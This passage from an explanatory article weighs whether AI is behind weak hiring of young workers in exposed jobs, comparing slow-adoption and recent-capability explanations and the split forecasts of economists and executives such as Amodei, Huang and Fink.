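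If slow adoption is the main reason, the next two years should look like the last two. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. But a firm can count as a user even if only a few of its staff draft emails with a chatbot. The gap for young workers, if it kept growing at its recent pace, would go from 19% to about 23% by mid-2027 and 28% by mid-2028. Older workers would mostly keep their jobs, and unemployment would rise slowly if at all.

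If the explanation is that AI has only just become good enough, the trend should break. The best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs companies said they were cutting because of it. On this view, data up to the summer of 2026 would be nearly useless as a guide to what comes next. Hiring in exposed jobs should fall much faster in 2027, and the fall should start to affect people in their thirties and forties. By 2028, layoffs in office work should be rising even if the rest of the economy is healthy.

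This last explanation fits the earlier data poorly. The gap for young workers had already reached 15% by July 2025, when AI still failed nearly all of those freelance projects. Either much weaker tools were enough to put employers off hiring beginners, or much of the gap had other causes. The gap has also widened slightly more slowly as AI has improved, growing by 15 points in the 32 months before July 2025 and by four in the next eleven. If the gap shrank in 2027 while AI kept getting better, that would be good evidence that interest rates and the pandemic caused most of it.

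A recession would make all of this harder to interpret. Companies often cut staff and automate at the same time when sales fall, and young people suffer in any hiring slump. Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs would help only if the recession hit both kinds about equally.

### How far the forecasts disagree

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030, but Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't yet see a significant effect on the American labour market, Fortune reported. Both could be right, because McCrory was describing the present.

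Economists also disagree about the direction of the next change. Korinek expects wages to rise before they collapse, while Edlich and Slok think that AI is already holding wages down and will affect many more workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, who have some of the best data, decline to forecast.

Employers' organisations and executives are just as divided. The World Economic Forum projects 89 million net new jobs by 2032, with AI adding only 400,000 of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in AI as head of the chip maker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face the highest graduate unemployment in years, even without a recession. Unlike most of these forecasts, Fink's can already be checked, and Fairlie and Wu found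 no such spike that summer.
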